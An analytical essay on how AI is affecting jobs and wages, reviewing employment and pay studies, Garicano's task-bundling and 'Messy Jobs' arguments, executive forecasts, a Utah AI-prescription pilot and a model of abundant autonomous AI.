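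Unemployment figures give even less cause for alarm. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute finds that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause.

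Those results are more compatible with the payroll study than they seem. A graduate who can't get a job as a software developer may become a teacher or a shop manager, and then doesn't count as unemployed. Hiring in exposed occupations could fall a good deal before it affected the overall graduate unemployment rate.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

Danish data pose a more serious challenge. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. They made the same comparison between workplaces.

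The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out anything larger than 2%. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations or among people who used chatbots every day. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

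If AI were replacing young workers directly, the firms using it should have cut back more than others. But firms that don't use AI might also stop hiring, because they expect to need fewer people later or are losing business to competitors that use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both problems with comparing firms. Their comparison of states does suggest a link with adoption, since employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. But those states probably differ in many other ways, such as how much they depend on the technology industry.

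The Danish results also end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could finish long tasks alone. They are good evidence about the effects of early chatbots, which mostly assisted people. In the two-task model, employment can easily hold up when AI assists workers, so the results are little help in predicting what happens once employers can hand a whole task to AI.

In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time saved on other tasks in their job. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. This looks more like jobs widening than narrowing. However, the survey would miss anyone whose job had already disappeared, because people were reporting on their own work.

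### Work that pays for training

In their 2025 paper *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo give a reason why AI could harm junior workers in particular. They describe training as an exchange in which a junior worker, who wants an expert's knowledge but can't afford to buy it, does simple work in return. If AI does that work instead, the junior worker no longer has it to offer.

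Suppose a trainee at a law firm does document review worth $50,000 a year, and teaching the trainee takes $20,000 of a partner's time. The firm can afford to pay the trainee up to $30,000. If AI then does the same review for $10,000, the trainee's work is worth only $10,000 to the firm, and the trainee would have to pay the firm $10,000 a year to cover the rest of the teaching cost. The firm has little reason to cover this shortfall itself, because a trained lawyer can leave for a competitor.

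The arrangement could still survive. AI might make experienced lawyers more valuable, so trainees who could afford it would accept lower pay now in return for higher pay later. AI might also teach some of what the partner used to teach, which would make training cheaper.

Document review teaches trainees skills that will be useful for decades, mostly to other employers. Losing this training is an unbundling cost, but the firm that hands the review to AI doesn't bear most of it. Unlike the portrait studio, which bore the whole cost, a law firm may therefore split the trainee's job even when the lost training costs the profession more than the firm saves.

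The fall in hiring fits this model, as does another result in the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated how much occupations rely on knowledge from books and how much on knowledge from experience. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on book knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on experience. Only the result for experienced workers holds after adjusting for education.

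Starting pay is harder to reconcile with the model. If trainees' work became less valuable, employers should offer less for it before they stopped hiring altogether. In the ADP data, starting pay for young people shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Labour economists commonly find that employers offer fewer jobs rather than cut starting salaries. Because that may be happening here, the pay data neither confirm nor rule out the model.

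### Pay in exposed occupations

Other studies do find lower pay. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares US occupations within industries. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure to generative AI is associated with 4.9% lower wages in government data and no detectable change in employment. Starting wages are 10.8% lower in data from Revelio, which collects online job advertisements and career histories.

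A July 2026 estimate from the investment firm Apollo Global Management attracted more attention. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to compare those with high and low use of Claude, before and after 2023. It reports a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" in high-use occupations and no detectable effect on employment. According to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*, the decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, 5.4% and 4.0% in the next two, and insignificant in the best-paid.

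Apollo's 6.7% estimate is ambiguous, but it probably means that pay is 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been. Apollo puts the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* instead reports the estimate as 6.7 percentage points of wage growth. If pay normally grows by 3% a year, a fall of 6.7 points would mean pay cuts of 3.7% every year, while a 6.7% decline in the growth rate would leave growth of 2.8%.

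There are also reasons to doubt its size. Axios counts only 11 high-exposure occupations in the analysis, an average of fewer than three in each quarter of the wage scale. It also points out that data-centre construction has raised pay for electricians and builders, who are in the comparison group, so pay in exposed occupations could look worse even if AI had no effect on it. The investment firm also has money at stake in how AI affects company profits, although its conclusion resembles that of Azar and colleagues.

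The Dallas Fed finds no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations since late 2022. Average weekly pay in computer systems design, a highly exposed industry, rose by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. The larger rise could partly reflect who remained in the industry, as with travel agents' earnings.

AI's effect on pay may vary too much between occupations for a single average to be useful. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries (summarised in King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). They found that advertisements fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks, such as a human-resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialised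 ones, as with junior software engineers.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern for older computers. If it holds for AI, a study that combines both kinds of occupation could find almost any average effect, including none, depending on its mix of the two. It is unclear from the pattern, however, whether employers split these jobs. Klein Teeselink and Carey also found that job advertisements fell more in countries where it is hard to dismiss people, probably because employers there hesitate to hire workers AI might soon replace. Some of the decline may therefore be due to what employers expect AI to do.

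### Measuring how strong a bundle is

None of these studies tests the bundle argument directly, because there is no accepted measure of unbundling cost, the cost of separating a job's tasks. Suppose half of all exposed occupations are weak bundles that lose 10% of their jobs, and the other half are strong bundles that gain 10%. The average change across exposed occupations would be zero, just as it would be if AI had no effect on anyone. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know which occupations are weak bundles and which are strong. The Brookings review warns of "streetlamp bias", the habit of studying whatever the available data cover. Exposure scores are publicly available, but no statistical agency collects data on unbundling costs.

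The closest thing to a measure may be Bouquet and Sheffi's, which captures how concentrated a job's time is in a few tasks. A standard way to calculate concentration is to square each task's share of working time and add the results. A lorry driver who spends 90% of the time driving and 10% on paperwork scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, while a wedding photographer who divides time equally among five tasks scores 0.2. Jobs with high scores have little besides the main task to protect them, as with the long-haul drivers Imas worries about.

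But concentration doesn't measure how easily tasks can be separated. The staff photographer and the family photographer both divide their time equally between two tasks, so both score 0.5, although their unbundling costs are 0.1 and 0.6. The score also depends on how finely somebody divides the work into tasks. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes the same problem with exposure scores.

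Measuring the unbundling cost directly would require data from inside firms. A company could randomly assign some teams to use AI as an assistant and others to hand the same task to AI completely. For the second group, the unbundling cost is the total cost of the service minus the pay for the work people still do and the price of the AI. In the staff-portrait studio this would be 1.3 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.1. The total would have to include the cost of mistakes, complaints and lost customers, which take months to appear. Running such trials in every occupation would be impractical, but trials in a few dozen could show whether cheaper measures, such as expert ratings or time concentration, predict the unbundling cost well enough to use elsewhere.

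Researchers would then need to choose an outcome to measure. Whether the task leaves the job is a better choice than employment, since the model predicts that weak bundles will narrow however customers respond to lower prices. Employment also depends on demand, so a study that used it but ignored demand could reject the theory when it was true, or support it by accident.

Repeated surveys like the one by Bick and colleagues could supply that information if researchers followed the same workers and asked them who or what had taken over the tasks they no longer did. With records of which employers had adopted AI, researchers could compare workers who had equally exposed tasks and employers using the same AI, but whose jobs differed in how costly they were to split.

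## Whether more capable AI will break strong bundles

The main objection to the bundle argument is that AI keeps changing, so strong bundles may not stay strong. A bundle is strong only while its tasks are costly to separate. AI that keeps track of context and handles surprises would make separating them inexpensive, and AI that does every task in the job would make separation unnecessary. Strong bundles would then delay job losses without preventing them. A researcher who measured every job's unbundling cost this year might also have to repeat the work next year.

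### What Amodei and Suleyman predict

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Garicano wrote his Silicon Continent essay after Amodei repeated the jobs forecast on Fox News, where he named finance, consulting, law and technology.

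Mustafa Suleyman's forecast for lawyers, accountants and other office workers has a shorter deadline, 12 to 18 months from early 2026, but it concerns tasks. He didn't say how many of these people would lose their jobs, so the forecast could come true without contradicting Garicano. (In the William Blair interview, Garicano attributes Suleyman's words to Amodei, which hides this difference.)

Amodei's statements have varied since. In May 2026 he suggested that people would do more of whatever AI left to them, according to Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). A month later he wrote that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in a technology that reproduces human cognitive abilities so broadly, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). By September Anthropic was describing three levels of disruption. Jassem's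 *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) gives its headline figure for a four-year period.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had not significantly affected the US labour market (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That is consistent with most of the employment data, but it can't refute a forecast about what will happen by 2030.

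### Why a strong bundle might not last

A reader commented on Garicano's Silicon Continent essay that its arguments "only hold against a frozen version of the technology". The reader wrote that computing power has grown steadily for more than a decade and AI's abilities have grown with it, so the AI of 2030 will look nothing like today's. AI may also improve faster once it does its own research.

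The reader then goes through Garicano's reasons for bundling. AI that could handle unpredictable requests wouldn't need to pass difficult customers to a person. If it could carry unwritten context from one session to the next, it would have access to what the family told the photographer. The reader adds that it could reconcile people with different interests as they negotiate.

The two-task model takes the unbundling cost as given and doesn't predict that it will stay the same, so the objection applies more to Garicano's forecast than to the paper. Writers describing the three economists' work also accept that AI can lower this cost. Coy writes that coordinating with an AI collaborator is nearly free. If that were already true of most work, few strong bundles would be left.

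The objection holds only if the unbundling cost falls faster than the advantage of handing over the task. The family-portrait studio has an unbundling cost of 0.6 and would split the job if that cost fell below 0.3. If the cost falls by 20% a year and nothing else changes, the studio splits the job after just over three years. But the AI that assists the photographer would probably improve too. If the photographer's retouching time and the price of autonomous retouching also fall by 20% a year, the threshold falls as fast as the unbundling cost, and the studio never splits the job.

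This is little comfort to the photographer. After ten years of such progress, retouching a session would take about three minutes of the photographer's time instead of thirty. The whole session would take an hour and three minutes, compared with an hour if the studio had split the job, so both arrangements would provide almost the same amount of work per portrait. AI can therefore remove most of a strong bundle's protection without breaking the bundle, by making the worker much faster at one of the bundled tasks.

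### The last tenth of a job

In May 2026, Amodei said more optimistically that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". He expected the remaining 10% to grow until it filled people's working time and made them about ten times as productive.

Whether everyone stays employed then depends on demand. Suppose a service costs 1 when people do all the work, and AI adds 0.05 to the cost however much of the work it does. If wages stay the same and prices follow costs, the elasticity needed to keep everyone in work rises as the human share shrinks:

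| Work left to people | Price | Sales needed to keep everyone in work | Demand elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 10 times as many | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 100 times as many | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.051 | 1,000 times as many | 2.3 |

Cutting the human share of the work from 1% to 0.1% hardly lowers the price, because by then most of the price pays for AI. But the firm needs another tenfold increase in sales to keep the same number of workers. Coyle, who asks how many tax forms anybody wants to fill out, notes that *Messy Jobs* also predicts that demand for some services will run out.

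Amodei seems to expect a similar sequence. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作*, he has said that AI will at first amplify what junior white-collar workers can do, then take over their jobs as automation approaches 100%. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, Garicano describes nearly the same path for simple jobs, with workers becoming more productive and richer "until their work is worth nothing".

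The two men therefore agree about what happens once AI can do nearly all of a job by itself, but disagree about how many jobs that applies to. They also disagree less about junior jobs than one would expect from their argument over "half". Garicano says the disruption of junior careers is real, and he told William Blair that companies probably can't hire as many juniors as before.

### The three tiers in *Messy Jobs*

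Garicano, Li and Wu give a fuller answer in their book *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach*, where they rank knowledge work by how messy it is. They launched the book in Hong Kong on 21 June 2026, according to CAMO (2026), the research centre that Li directs. In a passage quoted by Petrilli (2026) in *AI, Messy Jobs, and the Future of Schooling*, they put filling in a tax return from payslips at the least messy end and running a factory or a family at the other, because it involves many tasks that are hard to specify in advance, hard to separate and often full of conflict.

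Garicano divided jobs into three tiers in his Princeton talk. The examples below come from Coy and the expected shares from Markus' Academy.

| Tier | Kind of work | Examples | Expected share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single task with a result that is easy to check | Writing a specified function, drafting a routine clause | A few per cent |
| 2 | Thinking combined with social or physical work | Nurse, shop manager, factory manager | Most |
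| 3 | Authority, trust and relationships | Entrepreneur, senior manager | At least a tenth |

Garicano's favourite example of a messy job is a bank manager who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances, but according to Owens, Garicano told an interviewer that the analysis "cannot just be peeled off" from the meeting with the client. His example of a clean job is truck driving, because other people load the truck and plan the route.

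If "a few per cent" refers to today's jobs, it looks low. America's three million truck drivers are about 2% of its workers, which leaves little room for bookkeeping clerks, routine programmers and customer-service agents. The figure may instead be the share of workers who will still do such work after AI has taken over most of it.

The tiers matter because Garicano expects AI to reach the autonomy threshold, where it can work without a person, in the first tier long before the others. In his New Year's letter, he adds that the threshold depends on law as well as technology. Many European countries still effectively ban Uber, and notaries survive because the law requires them. Where the law doesn't require a person, though, he expects even fields with very little tolerance for mistakes to switch to unsupervised AI eventually. He therefore concedes a good deal to the objection, since people's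 role as checkers would be temporary unless governments protected it.

### What software agents can do in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Engineer's Codex (2026) reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of that work and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

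These projects fit the three economists' claim that difficulty offers little protection. They were enormous, but the old program showed what the new one had to do, and engineers could test whether the new one did it. Garicano had a similar experience with a smaller project. He told Mounk that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had his original files to copy from and took six to ten hours to repeat six months of research on European Parliament speeches for a new topic.

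The projects also count against part of Garicano's reply. He told William Blair that AI companies can't train a system for "computer use" in general, because office workers do something different every ten minutes and the training for each messy job would be enormous. His argument depends on AI having to learn each job separately. Claude is a general model, and nobody had to build a special version of it to study parliamentary speeches or rewrite Bun.

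Research is much less clearly specified than rewriting a program. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so it hadn't passed the autonomy threshold. But such a large increase in six months makes it hard to believe that messy work will stay out of AI's reach for long.

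### Who decides when people disagree

Garicano also replies that organisations do more than process information. Marketing wants more advertising, engineers want more computing power, and lawyers want more procedures, so someone has to decide who loses. He thinks this protects managers' jobs even if AI becomes very good at analysing their options.

The theory behind this comes from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. No contract covers every situation, so somebody needs the right to decide what it leaves open. Garicano calls this a residual decision right. In his example, a construction contract requires a building to be ready in March but doesn't cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so the site manager decides. In Hart and Moore's work, such rights come from ownership. The owner of a machine decides how to use it in any situation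 the contract doesn't cover, and can let a manager make those decisions.

Garicano gives three reasons why AI can't hold these rights today:

- The decision often depends on things that people will tell only someone they trust.
- Other people need to be able to sue, dismiss or publicly blame whoever decides. When a product launch failed at Sonos, the audio company, it dismissed its chief executive and moved on.
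- People accept a decision they dislike more readily if they think the process was fair, which is why organisations hold so many meetings.

He also draws on Kenneth Arrow and Oliver Williamson to explain why trust is more than confidence in somebody's ability. Once a company has spent billions on a data centre, the city around it can demand concessions, because the company can't easily leave. People take that kind of risk more willingly with someone who will still be around later and has a reputation to lose.

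Garicano grants that AI could acquire this standing in principle. But he writes that "some human" will have to hold the residual decision rights until AI has its own equivalent of company registers, professional licences and courts.

That may be true, but fewer people may hold them. Suppose a firm has ten managers who each settle 20 disputes a week. AI then proposes a settlement for all 200, and the staff appeal one in ten to a manager. One manager can hear those 20 appeals and keep the right to overrule AI in the other 180 cases. If the staff distrust AI and appeal half of its decisions, the firm needs five managers. Procedural fairness can therefore greatly affect employment, but Garicano's essay gives no evidence of how people react when AI decides against them.

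People can also sue the business that operates an AI, in place of the worker who used to do the job. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, can sue the company. An AI agent has no reputation or assets of its own, but the business that operates it has both.

AI may also reduce the number of conflicts that need settling. Garicano's New Year's letter presents Base44 as an example of the opportunity for ambitious people. Maor Shlomo started the company as a side project with about $15,000. By Garicano's account, Shlomo hired no employees, used Claude to write 90% of the code that users interact with, and sold the company for $80 million. A company without marketing staff, engineers and lawyers doesn't need a manager to settle conflicts between them. It still has to deal with customers, regulators and business partners, so some need for authority remains.

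In *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, the economist Pedro Serôdio makes a broader version of Garicano's argument. Employers pay wages because they can't write a contract covering everything a worker might need to do. He argues that a more intelligent AI wouldn't solve this, because it still couldn't see a worker's effort or intentions, and intelligence doesn't automatically create trust. His argument explains why firms that use people employ them instead of buying each task separately. It is a less convincing reason to keep using people, because a firm that replaces a worker with AI no longer has to worry about that worker's effort. But customers and suppliers would still have private information, and might share it only with a person.

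### The acne pilot in Utah

Medicine has some of the strictest rules about who may decide. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and then checks only a weekly sample.

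Suppose each check takes three minutes and the service grows to 200 patients a week. A physician would need ten hours to check everyone, but only half an hour to check a sample of ten.

The AI may be no better with the 501st patient than with the 100th, but the state changes how much unsupervised work it allows. The pilot therefore supports Garicano's point that governments help to set the autonomy threshold. It also supports the reader's point that governments can change the rules about accountability, and suggests they can do so gradually, without first giving AI the legal standing of a person. In American radiology, by contrast, the law still requires a doctor.

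The pilot deliberately limits the AI to a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, which reduces the harm a bad choice can do. Even a complete success would provide little evidence about whether AI should prescribe chemotherapy. But Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for long-term conditions, so the acne pilot isn't an isolated exception.

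In an ordinary appointment, a doctor examines the patient's skin, asks questions, chooses a treatment and signs the prescription. The pilot replaces the whole appointment for one kind of patient, rather than taking over just one of these tasks. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and two of them have only acne, the doctor loses a tenth of the work but still does every task for the other 18. Researchers checking whether doctors' jobs had narrowed would find no change in the tasks they do.

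The two-task model can't describe AI that does both tasks, because Garicano and colleagues assume that a person always supplies the residual task. The AI in Utah is more like the photo booth that replaced the family photographer, though it handles only the simplest cases. Some researchers predict a much more general version, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a "drop-in remote worker" that could take over a job as a new employee would. An employer who could use one wouldn't need to split the job.

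In such cases, the cost of separating tasks matters less than the cost of telling easy customers from difficult ones. Acne may be a good place to start because patients often know what they have. Where nobody can tell in advance which patients have simple problems, a clinic would have the same trouble with hand-offs as a customer-service firm.

### How fast firms reorganise

Even if AI could break most strong bundles, employers might take a long time to do it. Owens describes Garicano's research with Paul Heaton on American police departments that adopted crime-mapping computers in the 1990s and 2000s. Departments that only installed the technology saw no improvement in crime rates or in how many crimes they solved. Departments saw gains when they also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible for results. Serôdio adds that factories took about forty years to get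 the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign them around it.

These examples are good reasons to doubt Amodei's timetable, but they all come from existing organisations. Garicano writes in his New Year's letter that we usually get better companies by starting new ones. A new company can design its jobs around AI from the start, and it may take customers from firms that are still arguing about how to reorganise. Competition could also push existing firms to move faster. Paul Cheek of MIT argues that companies fall behind when they keep people involved in decisions that AI makes more efficiently, according to MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*.

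The speed of change matters even if new jobs replace the old ones. After his optimistic remark in May, Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy in unusual ways. Garicano accepts that the transition could be hard. He reminded Mounk that British wages stagnated or fell for decades during the Industrial Revolution before most workers benefited.

### If autonomous AI became abundant

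In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Garicano considers what would happen if AI could do whole jobs. He asks when AI would replace people as engines replaced horses, and answers that it depends on what remains scarce.

In the chapter, work consists of solving problems, and each solved problem is worth 1. A person's or an AI's knowledge is the share of problems it can solve. The chapter builds on a model by Ide and Talamas (2025), in which the best autonomous AI moves people towards routine work. Suppose AI can solve 80% of problems. Garicano's three cases are then:

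| | Cost of renting AI's computing capacity | Price of a problem to work on | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity is scarce | 0.8 | 0 | Everyone works |
| Capacity is plentiful and AI can work alone | 0 | 0.8 | Those who know less than AI lose their jobs |
| Capacity is plentiful but every problem needs a person | 0 | 0 | Everyone works, and wages move closer together |

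In the middle case, the owners of the problems collect the income. If people's knowledge were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 80% of people would be out of work, rising to 95% once AI could solve 95% of problems. So Garicano's model allows for the mass unemployment that his essay rules out for rich countries that can fund the transition.

He argues that this outcome requires a third condition besides autonomy and plentiful computing capacity, which is that new problems for AI to solve are expensive to find. Entrepreneurs can create such problems by turning a vague need into a task that somebody can specify, check and safely pay for. Garicano calls the expense the packaging cost. If it is 0.5 and the AI solves 80% of problems, creating new ones is profitable, and entrepreneurs keep doing it until computing capacity becomes scarce again and costs 0.3 to rent. People then keep a positive wage,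 because their time saves valuable computing capacity. If the packaging cost is 0.9, entrepreneurs create no new problems and the middle case returns.

A positive wage could still be low. If capacity costs 0.3, an employer has no reason to pay more than that to somebody who can solve only as many problems as AI. The result also assumes that a solved problem is always worth 1, however many AI has already solved. Demand for most services weakens as people get more of them, so entrepreneurs might run out of profitable problems even if packaging them cost very little. Computing capacity also still costs money. The AI bill for GitHub's rewrite was about $120,000, according to Engineer's Codex.

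Garicano wants the packaging cost to be low but relies on the unbundling cost being high, and the two overlap. To take a task out of a job, an employer has to specify it, supply the right information and check the result. An entrepreneur has to do much the same to create a new task for AI. If a customer-service firm finds a cheap way to do this, it can take routine calls away from its staff, and it can also offer support to thousands of small shops that could never afford it before. The staff benefit only if the new business needs people too, or uses so much computing capacity that hiring a person is still worthwhile.
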